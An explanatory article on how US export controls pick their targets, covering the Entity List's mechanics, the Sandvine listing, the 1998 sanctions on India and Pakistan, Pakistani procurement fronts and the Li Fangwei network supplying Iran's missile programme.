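# Listing companies and sanctioning states: how export controls on advanced technology choose their targets

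## How governments restrict exports to a company and to a whole country

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or know-how may leave a country, or reach certain recipients, only with government permission. Governments control arms this way, and also a much larger class of things that have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, chemicals and computer chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules apply to an item "subject to the EAR" wherever it is, so an American-made part in a Dubai warehouse is still covered.

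A government that wants to keep a technology from a rival can restrict exports to particular companies or to a whole country. BIS restricts exports to companies mainly by listing them, which means adding them to the Entity List, a published list of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom specified items may be exported only with a licence. To restrict exports to a country, the United States uses country-wide controls, which require a licence for exports to any recipient there, and in the extreme case an embargo, which is a near-total ban on trade. These measures are the export part of sanctions on a state, the penalties one government imposes on another for its conduct. Other governments have similar tools. China keeps an export control list of foreign parties, to whom nobody may send Chinese dual-use goods without the commerce ministry's authorisation. *Dueling Lists*, a guide by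 the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, counts roughly 100 or more parties on that list.

### What an exporter has to find out

Before shipping an item, an American exporter must establish what it is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it. Any one of these can trigger a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that when a company comes off the list, only the licence requirement added by the listing is removed. An exporter shipping to that company still has to check how the rules classify the item, which country it is bound for, and whether it will end up in a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme.

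BIS lists sensitive goods in the Commerce Control List and gives each kind a code. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and normally need no licence. For listed items, the need for a licence depends on the destination as well as the code, so the same machine may need no licence for Canada but require one for China.

A country-wide control requires a licence for goods going to a particular country, whoever the buyer is. A listing restricts exports to a particular company, and BIS applies it even when the company takes delivery at an address or in a country that the entry does not mention. A listed company can try to evade the restriction by changing its name or buying through a front. Country-wide controls can be evaded by sending goods through an unrestricted country. Officials call this diversion, a term that also covers any other passing on of legally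 exported goods to a forbidden recipient.

### Reading an entry

The Entity List is a long table in the regulations, sorted by country. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods to weapons programmes, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for adding names. The entry for Sandvine, a network-software company from Waterloo, Ontario, shows all the usual parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) added the company on 27 February 2024, under Canada and five other countries where it had addresses.

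The entry begins with the name "Sandvine Incorporated", one alias ("Sandvine Inc.") and a street address, and refers to the addresses in the other countries. Aliases carry the same restrictions as the main name, and much of the work is keeping them up to date. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), by Koren and Spicher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives the example of Tenco Technology Company. BIS listed it in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company took new and seemingly unrelated names.

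The next column gives the licence requirement, which for Sandvine covered "all items subject to the EAR". That includes EAR99 goods, so a supplier needed a licence even for an office printer. Many entries are this broad, though some cover only goods on all or part of the Commerce Control List. The following column gives the licence review policy. Sandvine's was the most common one, a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. Exporters can always apply for a licence, as Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) reminded them, but they generally cannot use a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR that lets routine shipments go without an application. The last column cites the notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily gazette, that made or changed the entry.

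Some entries also carry a numbered footnote, which extends the entry to certain goods made outside the United States. It does this through a foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to goods because American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Footnote 5, for instance, concerns foreign-made chipmaking equipment. In November 2026, BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over whether it had diverted Nvidia's AI chips to China, but did not give it footnote 4. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, who objected that without the footnote the listing would do essentially nothing, because a Taiwanese firm makes nearly all of those chips. McGuire seems to have overstated the problem, since a separate rule already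 applies the EAR to advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and a listing adds the presumption of denial. The remaining gap is in less advanced chips and networking parts made abroad.

The entry applies whenever the listed party has a role in the transaction, as buyer, end user, or middleman who takes delivery. The restrictions therefore cover a shipment to an unlisted customer if it goes through a listed freight forwarder. Branch offices are part of the listed company and share its restrictions, but separately incorporated subsidiaries have not automatically shared them. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) describes a rule to cover subsidiaries that listed companies own by half or more. The rule took effect in September 2025, but the bureau suspended it within weeks. BIS can also list an address without naming a company, if it thinks goods sent there run a high risk of diversion, and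 then everyone who trades from that address needs a licence.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose a company, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees in turn, and finally to the President.

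The standard for listing a company is fairly low. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples: supporting terrorism, supplying weapons in ways that harm US interests, and obstructing an inspection. Protecting human rights abroad counts as a foreign policy interest. A company can be listed without having broken any US rule, and the risk may come from something outside its control, such as its government's repeated refusal to let US officials check where goods went. Americans cannot be put on the list. Congress exempted these rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, so a company can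 learn of its listing on the day it takes effect.

BIS can also write to an individual exporter to say that it now needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The customer's name need not appear on any public list, and other suppliers may not know about the requirement.

A vote, however, does not restrict anyone until BIS publishes the result. By June 2026 the committee had approved listing more than 100 companies that BIS had not yet named publicly, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report in Malay Mail. Reuters's sources said Commerce was withholding the names to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By Koren and Spicher's count, additions to the Entity List came every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but they stopped after October 2025. They resumed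 on 23 November 2026 with Megaspeed and six companies linked to it, according to the news report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Because of that pause, an older count of the list is still roughly right. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, counted more than 3,400 entities in September 2025. A rule the next month added 26 entities and three addresses, according to International Trade Insights, and the seven companies followed in November 2026. The total at the end of that month was probably a little above Kharon's figure.

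A listed company that wants to be removed sends the committee a written request in English, with its reasons and supporting documents. The committee has 30 days to review it, but BIS looks at the request first and may take longer. The restrictions stay in place until the removal appears in the *Federal Register*. A refusal is final, with no appeal inside the bureau. Under the voting rule, a single agency that still distrusts the company can block its removal until someone senior overrules that agency.

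### Sandvine, February to October 2024

Sandvine sold technology for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network. Operators use it to manage congestion, but it can also identify the websites a government wants to block and the people who visit them. BIS listed Sandvine because it had supplied the Egyptian government, which used the technology to monitor the web on a mass scale, block news, and target political actors and human rights activists. Shipments already on their way to Sandvine when it was listed had until 28 March to arrive. After that, an American supplier needed a licence to send it anything, and BIS would presumably refuse one.

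The listing restricted what Sandvine could receive. It did not order the company to stop selling to Egypt, nor did it remove anything from Egyptian networks. It put pressure on Sandvine by making ordinary business difficult until the company gave the committee a reason to take it off the list.

Sandvine replaced much of its leadership and rebuilt its business around customers in democracies. In September it announced plans for an adviser who would report directly to the board and to a new human rights subcommittee (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). It set up an ethics committee to vet business decisions and promised part of its profits to protecting rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced Sandvine's removal from the list on 21 October in *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). By then the company had left 32 non-democratic countries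 and was leaving another 24. The listing had lasted just under eight months. The company later took the name AppLogic Networks.

Sandvine is a very clear case of a listing followed by the conduct it was meant to bring about. Matthew Borman, then a senior Commerce official, called it an example of how the list can "shape corporate behavior". But the evidence is mostly about the company's own actions, such as the countries it left and the committees it formed. BIS did not say what became of the equipment in Egypt or whether people there faced any less surveillance. The digital-rights group Access Now, in *Proceed with caution* (2024), welcomed the reforms but doubted that anyone could yet know whether they would last, and worried about a precedent for letting companies off too early. Sandvine was also easy to influence, because it had customers in democracies to fall back on and the listing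 committee could name conduct that it was able to give up. A state missile institute has no such alternative line of business. Removal from the list also does not always mean reform. On the same day, BIS removed a Chinese company, Hefei Bitland, because it had dissolved.

### Other American lists, and what listing leaves alone

Newspapers use "the blacklist" for several lists that have very different effects. The Unverified List, for example, names companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to verify. Communications Daily describes the paperwork that follows a listing.

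| List | Kept by | Who is on it | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Foreign parties that act, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Sending them the items named in their entry without a licence, which BIS usually refuses |
| Denied Persons List | BIS | People and companies that have lost their export privileges | Dealings in items subject to the EAR that breach the terms of the denial order |
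| Unverified List | BIS | Parties whose use of goods BIS could not check | No general ban. Exporters lose the use of licence exceptions, must file export data, and in some cases need a signed statement from the buyer |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Military end users | Sending them a specified set of items without a licence, which BIS usually refuses |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | People, companies and other bodies under financial sanctions | Nearly all dealings with Americans, who must also freeze any property of theirs that they hold |

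The Treasury's list is the only one of the five that generally stops Americans from buying from those on it. The Entity List governs exports, and it does not forbid purchases from a listed company, or bank transfers to pay for them, as long as the deal does not involve an unlawful export. Unless another rule prevents it, a listed manufacturer can therefore keep its American customers even if it loses its American suppliers. BIS still advises buyers to be careful, because the goods may contain American parts that the seller was not allowed to receive.

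Restrictions on a listed university cover its professors and other employees but not its students, whom BIS does not regard as an integral part of the institution. An American shop may sell a controlled item over the counter to a visiting representative of a listed company, unless the shop knows that the visitor plans to take it home without a licence.

### One fan and one chip

Suppose four customers order an ordinary cooling fan, classed as EAR99, from an American wholesaler. The first is a German firm on no list, so the wholesaler can ship the fan without a licence. The second is a listed firm whose entry, like Sandvine's, covers all items subject to the EAR. The wholesaler needs a licence to sell it the fan and will probably not get one, even if this firm is also in Germany. The third, an unlisted firm in China, can buy the fan without a licence unless the wholesaler knows it is for a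 missile. The country-wide control on China covers particular technologies, such as Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, which fall under code 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The fourth, a firm in North Korea, normally cannot buy the fan because the embargo covers ordinary goods as well as sensitive ones.

The same four firms then order the chip. The German firm can still buy it without a licence if neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country, and if it does not plan to rent out large amounts of computing power to companies that are. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 had required a licence for such chips worldwide, but BIS never enforced that requirement and formally replaced it with narrower ones in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The listed firm again needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial.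 The unlisted Chinese firm, which could buy the fan without a licence, needs one for the chip because it is in China. The North Korean firm is subject to both the embargo and the chip controls.

For a company in China, a listing extends the licence requirement to the fan and every other ordinary item, on top of the country-wide control. It also usually settles in advance how BIS will answer an application, which a country-wide requirement leaves open. Since 19 November 2026 the chip has also needed a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain companies based in the United States, and BIS may well grant some of those licences. The advantage of a country-wide control is that it covers buyers US officials do not know about.

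The licence requirement for the chip changes if the German customer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The rules for advanced chips include a headquarters test, which treats a company as belonging to the country where it, or its ultimate parent, is based. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), even before the November rule the chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and also for companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever in the world they took delivery. The test extends a country-wide control beyond the country's borders, and exporters have to find out who owns the customer to apply it.

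### What the controls are for, and what they cost

Whether export restrictions work depends on what the government wanted from them. It may want to deny the target an item altogether, to delay a programme or make it more expensive, to coerce the target into changing its conduct, or to signal disapproval to the target or to others who are watching. Officials often combine these aims. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed about 80 companies in March 2025, it spoke of restricting China's capacity to acquire and develop the fastest supercomputers, disrupting Iran's access to drones and hindering nuclear and missile programmes. These goals amount to delay more than denial. BIS's *Commerce Adds 26 Entities to the Entity List* (2024), issued on the day of Sandvine's removal, shows the signalling aim,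 quoting the head of the bureau as saying that the new listings "send a message to malicious actors".

Export controls can aim to deny, delay, coerce or signal, and each aim needs different evidence of success. Denial fails if the target obtains the item. Delay is much harder to show, because it requires an estimate of how fast the programme would have advanced without the controls. Coercion can be judged by comparing the target's conduct before and after the controls, provided nothing else explains the change. Signalling is the easiest success to claim, because publishing the notice sends the signal, but it is probably the least informative unless somebody responds by behaving differently. The aims can also conflict. Coercion works only if the target believes that reform will get it off the list, so a rule that lets one agency block a removal suits denial better.

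Export controls also hurt the country that imposes them. Its companies lose sales and spend money checking customers, and foreign buyers may look for suppliers outside American reach. The target's government can also retaliate. According to Koren and Spicher, the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries would have added restrictions on an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and Washington suspended the rule after the two presidents met that October. The same truce led to the long pause in new listings. Some of the companies whose listings were delayed had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland, one of the Reuters sources said, and these were obscure firms whose American suppliers might have had no way of knowing what they did without a listing.

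## India and Pakistan after the 1998 nuclear tests

The Entity List grew out of a worry that ordinary goods would reach weapons laboratories. The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which began in 1990, let the Commerce Department require a licence for goods that normally needed none. The department had to see an unacceptable risk that the buyer would use them for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or pass them to somebody who would. The rule covered even buyers whose main business was not weapons. In 1997 the department began publishing the Entity List, which named some of these buyers.

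*The Entity List* (Federation of American Scientists, 1997) reproduces the list as it stood on 1 October of that year, when it had eleven entries. One covered Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories and anything else connected to the atomic ministry in their two closed towns. Another covered the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Israel had two entries, India four and Pakistan three.

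Nine of the eleven entries applied to all items subject to the EAR. The entry for Ben-Gurion University in Israel applied only to computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second, the measure of computing speed in the rules at the time). It had an upper limit because faster computers already needed a licence for Israel, whoever the buyer was. The thresholds for today's AI chips use a different measure and are vastly higher.

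The other narrow entry was for Bharat Electronics, an Indian state-owned manufacturer, and it did not cover EAR99 goods. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999), officials reviewed 1,368 applications to supply the company, worth $146.9 million, in the year to April 1998. Before India's nuclear tests, they reviewed these applications with a presumption of approval.

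### Sanctions on the two states

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. President Clinton had little choice about how to respond, because the Glenn Amendment of 1994 requires the President to sanction any country that explodes a nuclear device, unless it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. He must cut off foreign aid other than food and humanitarian help, end arms sales and military financing, and refuse government credit and loan guarantees. He must also oppose non-humanitarian loans from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), stop American banks from lending to the country's government, and prohibit exports of certain dual-use goods.

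Nobody had used the law before, and it proved hard to apply. The Treasury drafted rules on bank lending but never issued them, partly because Congress had not defined "bank", "loan" or "government". The law also gave the President no power to waive the sanctions, as Morrow and Carriere (1999) point out in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*.

Congress soon gave the president power to ease the sanctions, at first to help wheat farmers in the Pacific Northwest, whose sales to Pakistan depended on US credit guarantees. Clinton exempted farm credit on 14 July. On 1 December he waived the bans on most other government credit and on bank lending, and allowed support for an IMF rescue of Pakistan. Much of the financial pressure on the two states lasted about six months.

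While it lasted, the United States had company. Morrow and Carriere count fourteen countries that suspended aid, and the whole G-7 group of rich democracies opposed new non-humanitarian loans. Japan alone cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India. Export controls were another matter. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), no other country imposed similar controls on dual-use goods. (This was the bureau now called BIS, which took its present name in 2002.)

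### Nearly 300 names

The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998) added two sets of export restrictions to the regulations on 19 November. The first was the country-wide control that the Glenn Amendment required. Under this policy, which the bureau had been applying since the summer, it would refuse to license goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons to anyone in either country, with exceptions for computers and for the safety of civil aircraft.

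The second part, which was the bureau's own idea, added 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani organisations to the Entity List, along with more than 200 of their subsidiaries. Congress later spoke of nearly 300 names. The list included government departments, "parastatal" companies (those with close links to the state), private manufacturers and military bodies. These listings took effect twelve days before Clinton eased the sanctions on the two states by waiving most of the credit bans.

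| Recipient in India or Pakistan | Goods that needed a licence under the 1998 rule | How the bureau treated applications |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons | Refusal, apart from the exceptions for computers and aircraft safety |
| Listed government bodies, parastatals and private companies | Everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods | Presumption of denial for most goods. For parastatals and private companies, a presumption of approval for existing business unrelated to nuclear or missile work |
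| Listed military bodies | Everything subject to the EAR except EAR99 goods | Refusal for most nuclear and missile goods, and a presumption of denial for the rest |

The rule was strictest for the organisations closest to nuclear weapons work. A listed laboratory of India's Department of Atomic Energy needed a licence to buy an ordinary American cooling fan, which a listed ordnance factory could still buy without one.

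The listing rule did not apply to subsidiaries that the bureau had not named, even if their parent was on the list. An American company could keep selling them ordinary goods as long as it did not know that the goods were for a forbidden use or user. (The ownership rule that BIS suspended in 2025 was meant to close this kind of gap.) The bureau responded by naming subsidiaries one at a time, which is why the list became so long.

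### What Commerce refused

Commerce refused applications for $5.7 million of exports to India in the year before the tests and $50.5 million in the year after. The Bureau of Export Administration attributed nearly 98 percent of the increase to the sanctions. About 95 percent of the sanctions-related refusals, or roughly $42 million, involved listed organisations. The other 5 percent, or roughly $2 million, fell under the country-wide control on nuclear and missile goods, which nobody in India could buy.

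The comparison exaggerates how much of the controls' effect came from the listings. Exporters have no reason to apply for a license they know the bureau will refuse, so a flat ban on nuclear-grade items produces few refusals. The listings affected thousands of routine sales, and many of those exporters had reason to apply because they had standing customers and some hope of an exception.

The export restrictions also affected some ordinary goods. In fiscal year 1999 Commerce refused 995 applications for India, and 79 percent of them were for EAR99 items. The bureau thought American firms had probably lost this business to other countries, since most of what it refused was "lower technology and widely available". It estimated the lost exports at more than $150 million in the first year, about 4 percent of American sales to India. But total exports to India fell by less than 3 percent in 1998,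 and in the first nine months of 1999 they were 8 percent above the 1998 level.

Commerce refused only 19 applications for exports to Pakistan in fiscal year 1999, worth $1.9 million, and only four of those involved a listed organisation. Pakistan had never bought much controlled technology from the United States, and the bureau described the new controls' effect on licensed trade as minimal. Almost the same rules led to hundreds of refusals for India but few for Pakistan, mostly because of what each country had been buying beforehand.

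The law required the bureau to judge whether the controls would achieve their purpose. The bureau answered with a modest claim about signalling, that the controls had "succeeded in expressing U.S. concern" about the tests.

### What the sanctions cost

The House Ways and Means Committee asked the U.S. International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency that studies trade, what the sanctions were costing. The commission's staff telephoned 269 companies and trade associations, but most did not reply. Of the 68 that took part, 43 said the sanctions had affected them or would affect them if Washington reimposed the parts it had waived. Exporters of industrial machinery reported $13 million to $15 million in lost sales, and several firms complained that customers now saw American companies as unreliable suppliers. The damage to their reputation may have lasted longer than the loss of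 orders, but the commission could not measure it.

To estimate the total, the staff used a model of the world economy that represents trade between 45 countries and regions. They reviewed about 3,000 categories of goods and selected some 850 that might contribute, directly or indirectly, to a nuclear or missile programme. They then ran the model as if all American exports of those goods to India and Pakistan had stopped and Washington had withdrawn its farm credit. Finally, they calculated the loss of national income that would leave each country equally badly off.

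| Country | Estimated cost | Share of 1995 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| India | $320 million | about 0.1% |
| Pakistan | $57 million | about 0.1% |
| United States | $161 million | about 0.002% |

The figure for Pakistan is the roughest. The model had no separate data for the country, so the staff took the result for a group of South Asian economies and assigned Pakistan 64 percent of it, the country's share of the group's output.

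The costs are small because other suppliers can replace American ones in the model. For instance, American exports of electrical and electronic goods to India fall by 73 percent, but most other suppliers sell about 21 percent more, and India's total imports of these goods fall by only 2.7 percent. Japan and Europe gain much of the business, and Indian factories raise their output a little.

The commission regarded its estimates as upper bounds because it had assumed that trade in all 850 categories would stop. That is fair for trade in goods, but the model left out the bans on export finance, bank loans and IMF help, so $320 million is not an upper bound on what the whole package of sanctions could cost India. The Indian government's estimate for 1998 was $1.5 billion. The commission's estimates are also little help in judging the listings, because the staff modelled a ban on certain goods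 for every buyer in the country, whereas most of the applications Commerce refused were for ordinary goods going to particular buyers.

Morrow and Carriere studied the financial effects of the sanctions. In the three months from April 1998, the net flow of capital into India was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, equal to about one percent of GDP. India made up the loss within months by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Morrow and Carriere found a much larger effect on Pakistan, which had small reserves and needed the IMF. By late 1998 Pakistan had fallen more than $1.5 billion behind on its debts. The country was already in economic trouble before the tests, so it is hard to say how much of this the sanctions caused. Still, the loss of investment and loans seems to have hurt Pakistan far more than any denial of export licenses.

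### The weapons programmes

None of these figures shows that either country built its weapons more slowly. A refused application shows only that an American company did not make a sale. The refusal delayed a weapon only if the buyer needed the item for weapons work, could not find it elsewhere, and was held up while looking. Commerce had good reason to suspect that buyers could find the items elsewhere, and it was often doubtful that a large company like Bharat Electronics needed them for weapons work.

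The limited evidence on the weapons programmes themselves does not suggest much delay. India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and Pakistan's Khan Research Laboratory, both central to their countries' bomb programmes, were already on the list in October 1997, seven months before the tests. This is weak evidence against listing, because both countries had by then spent decades on the work. In April 1999, with the full set of listings in force, India test-fired the Agni-II, a new medium-range missile, and Pakistan fired its own missiles within days.

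Sanctions more plausibly delayed a conventional programme, India's Light Combat Aircraft. Its developer, the Aeronautical Development Agency, was on the Entity List, and after the tests Lockheed Martin had to stop helping with the flight-control system. Indian engineers finished the work themselves, and the aircraft first flew in January 2001. But the project had already been running late for years, and the ban on military cooperation probably mattered more than the Entity List.

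Coercion is easier to judge, because the State Department published its aims in June 1998 (reproduced in Morrow and Carriere). Washington wanted both countries to stop nuclear testing, sign the treaty banning such tests, refrain from testing or deploying missiles, stop making material for bombs, and reduce tensions over Kashmir.

Neither country has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, but India declared a moratorium in May of that year, before Washington announced the details of its sanctions. Neither has signed the test-ban treaty. Both kept making bomb material and testing missiles, and they fought a small war in Kashmir in the summer of 1999.

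Morrow and Carriere declined to judge the sanctions' effect on policy, arguing that Washington had eased them too quickly for a fair test. That argument is reasonable for the bans on loans and credit but weaker for the export controls, which stayed in place for more than three years.

### How India came off the list

In October 1999 Congress became the first to object to the length of the list, declaring that applying controls so broadly was inconsistent with American security interests. It wanted controls only on organisations that made "direct and material contributions" to weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and only on goods that could help them do so.

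The Bureau of Export Administration responded in March 2000 with *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000), which removed 51 Indian organisations from the list and no Pakistani ones. Those removed included two ordnance clothing factories, two parachute factories, the Defence Food Research Laboratory, the Defence Institute of Psychological Research and the Institute of Mathematical Sciences, which gives some idea of how broad the list had been. Denying American goods to a military clothing factory seems unlikely to have delayed India's Agni missile.

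For the government bodies and companies still on the list, the same rule replaced the presumption of denial for EAR99 goods with a presumption of approval. The bureau expected more applications, presumably from exporters who had not bothered to apply while refusal was nearly certain. Refusals for India fell from 995 in fiscal year 1999 to 244 the following year. Washington made the changes because it had decided that the list was poorly targeted, not in response to any concession from India.

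The larger easing of restrictions came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan. On 22 September President George W. Bush waived the remaining Glenn Amendment sanctions on both countries. Within days the bureau ended the blanket refusal of nuclear and missile goods and took most of the remaining Indian names off the list. Neither government had given up any weapons, and India benefited from a waiver whose timing had far more to do with Pakistan.

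After that, BIS removed Indian organisations from the list as relations improved. It removed the Indian space agency's headquarters in 2004, during talks on a wider strategic partnership, and several of the agency's centres and some civilian nuclear plants in 2005. In 2011 it removed nine more space and defence organisations, including missile makers. In January 2025 it removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research and Indian Rare Earths, all of which had been on the October 1997 list. BIS said this would make it easier to cooperate on energy. The White House national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced the plan in Delhi a few days before.

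India tightened its own export laws in 2005 and, under a nuclear agreement with the United States, opened its civilian reactors to international inspection. Officials who wanted the removals could point to both changes. But India kept its nuclear weapons and went on adding to them, and the Bhabha centre was still central to that work when BIS took it off the list. Diplomacy seems to have been the main reason for the removals. The biggest change was in Washington's view of India, which it had come to see as a partner against China.

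Pakistan tested in the same month as India and came under nearly the same rules. Like India, it has not tested since, yet its main weapons laboratories have stayed on the list. One large difference in conduct is that A. Q. Khan, who founded the Pakistani laboratory named after him, sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, while India had no such scandal. That could justify a harder line on Pakistan, but it does not explain why India's weapons work stopped mattering.

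This history is discouraging for the use of listings as coercion. Sandvine could see which conduct had put it on the list, and it was removed after it stopped. An Indian laboratory director would have learned that reforming the laboratory made little difference, and that the best hope was a better relationship between India and the United States.

### Pakistan's suppliers since 2024

Recent listings for Pakistan have concentrated on companies that buy for its weapons programmes. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 16 Pakistani companies and organisations to its list. Seven had contributed to the ballistic missile programme, and the other nine were fronts and purchasing agents for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, listed since 2014.

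This organisation shows how a buyer can try to get around a listing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024), it had used front companies and middlemen since 2010 to hide from American exporters who would receive their goods and for what purpose. Some of the goods were for Pakistan's Air Weapons Complex, a state body responsible for cruise missiles and large drones, which has itself been on the list since 2016. The organisation began using fronts four years before its own listing in 2014, and BIS named these nine ten years after it. The listing may well have made its purchases slower and more expensive, but BIS published no figures on that.

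Five months later, in March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) named 19 more in Pakistan. It listed seven for helping the ballistic missile programme and twelve for contributing to "unsafeguarded" nuclear activities, meaning those outside international inspection. Exporters need a licence to supply any of the 19 with items subject to the EAR. Many have ordinary names that would be unlikely to make an exporter suspicious, such as Global Traders, Supply Source Co. and Resource Enterprises. The listing identifies them as buyers of concern, which a country-wide control on nuclear and missile goods does not do.

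The additions then seem to have stopped, and the long pause in all new listings followed in October 2025. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on the owner of a Pakistani arms supplier in the autumn of 2026, but The National's *Pakistani sanctioned by US for 'supplying weapons to Iran'* (2026) reports that the case concerned weapons for Iran's defence ministry. Koren and Spicher argue that a list which stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies over time, because purchasing networks keep moving to new intermediaries. Pakistan's networks have had more than a year to do so, which is much longer than it takes to register another company like Global Traders.

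## Li Fangwei and the supply of Iran's missile programme

Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, supplied Iran's missile programme from the port city of Dalian for at least a decade, while American officials named dozens of his companies and aliases. His purchasing network is one of the few that left enough evidence to show how such networks react when a government names their companies.

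Li's first company, LIMMT Economic and Trade, sold ordinary metals around the world. It also sold military materials to subsidiaries of Iran's Defense Industries Organization, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009). Its shipments included 15 tonnes of an aluminium alloy used almost entirely in long-range missiles and more than 24 tonnes of maraging steel, which is strong enough for missile bodies and for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. LIMMT was negotiating to supply 400 gyroscopes and 600 accelerometers, which missiles need for guidance. Li also dealt in graphite, some grades of which can withstand the heat inside a rocket nozzle.

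### Ten years of sanctions and charges

When the State Department or the Treasury names a company for sanctions, officials call it a designation. Most of the measures against Li were designations. BIS used the Entity List against the network only in 2014, and then it listed Li's suppliers. Iran Watch's *LIMMT Metallurgy and Minerals Company Ltd*, a profile on a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, gives the company's sanctions history law by law. The main steps, with the criminal cases, were these:

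| Date | Who acted | Law or list used | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | State Department | Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 | Barred LIMMT for two years from US government contracts, aid, arms sales and new export licences |
| June 2006 | Treasury | SDN List, under Executive Order 13382 | Froze LIMMT's property in the United States and forbade Americans to deal with it |
| February 2009 | State Department | Arms Export Control Act, Export Administration Act and Executive Order 12938 | Imposed further sanctions on LIMMT for spreading missile technology |
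| April 2009 | Treasury | SDN List, under Executive Order 13382 | Added Li himself and eight aliases of LIMMT |
| April 2009 | Manhattan District Attorney | New York criminal law | Charged Li and LIMMT with 117 counts of falsifying business records and one of conspiracy |
| April 2014 | Federal prosecutors | Mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Charged Li with sanctions violations, money laundering and fraud |
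| April 2014 | Treasury | SDN List | Added eight more front companies |
| April 2014 | State Department | Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program | Offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li's arrest or conviction |
| May 2014 | BIS | Entity List | Listed nine of Li's suppliers in China |

The 2004 designation was mild. It barred LIMMT from American government contracts, aid and arms, which a metals trader in Dalian probably had little use for. The State Department also stopped new licences for exports to LIMMT, but the company could still buy American goods that needed no licence.

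The Treasury's 2006 designation was a much bigger problem for Li, because foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks, which have to block payments involving anyone on the SDN List. Li carried on under other names. New York prosecutors charged that from November 2006 to September 2008 LIMMT sent and received dozens of payments under aliases, which put false entries in the records of Manhattan banks.

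In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed eight companies and people with a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR. It also listed an aircraft-manufacturing institute in Beijing, but with a presumption of approval for EAR99 goods and case-by-case review for other items. BIS gave no warning because, according to *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2014), the suppliers could have used the time to stock up on American goods or set up new aliases and addresses. The listing did not forbid these suppliers to sell to Li.

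### Four companies behind eight names

Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, followed Li's network through public sources. The college's *Li Fang Wei and LIMMIT* (2013) explained that the payments got through because banks' software compared each name with the sanctions lists, and Li's new names were not on them yet. Court papers named six large American banks that had processed his transactions.

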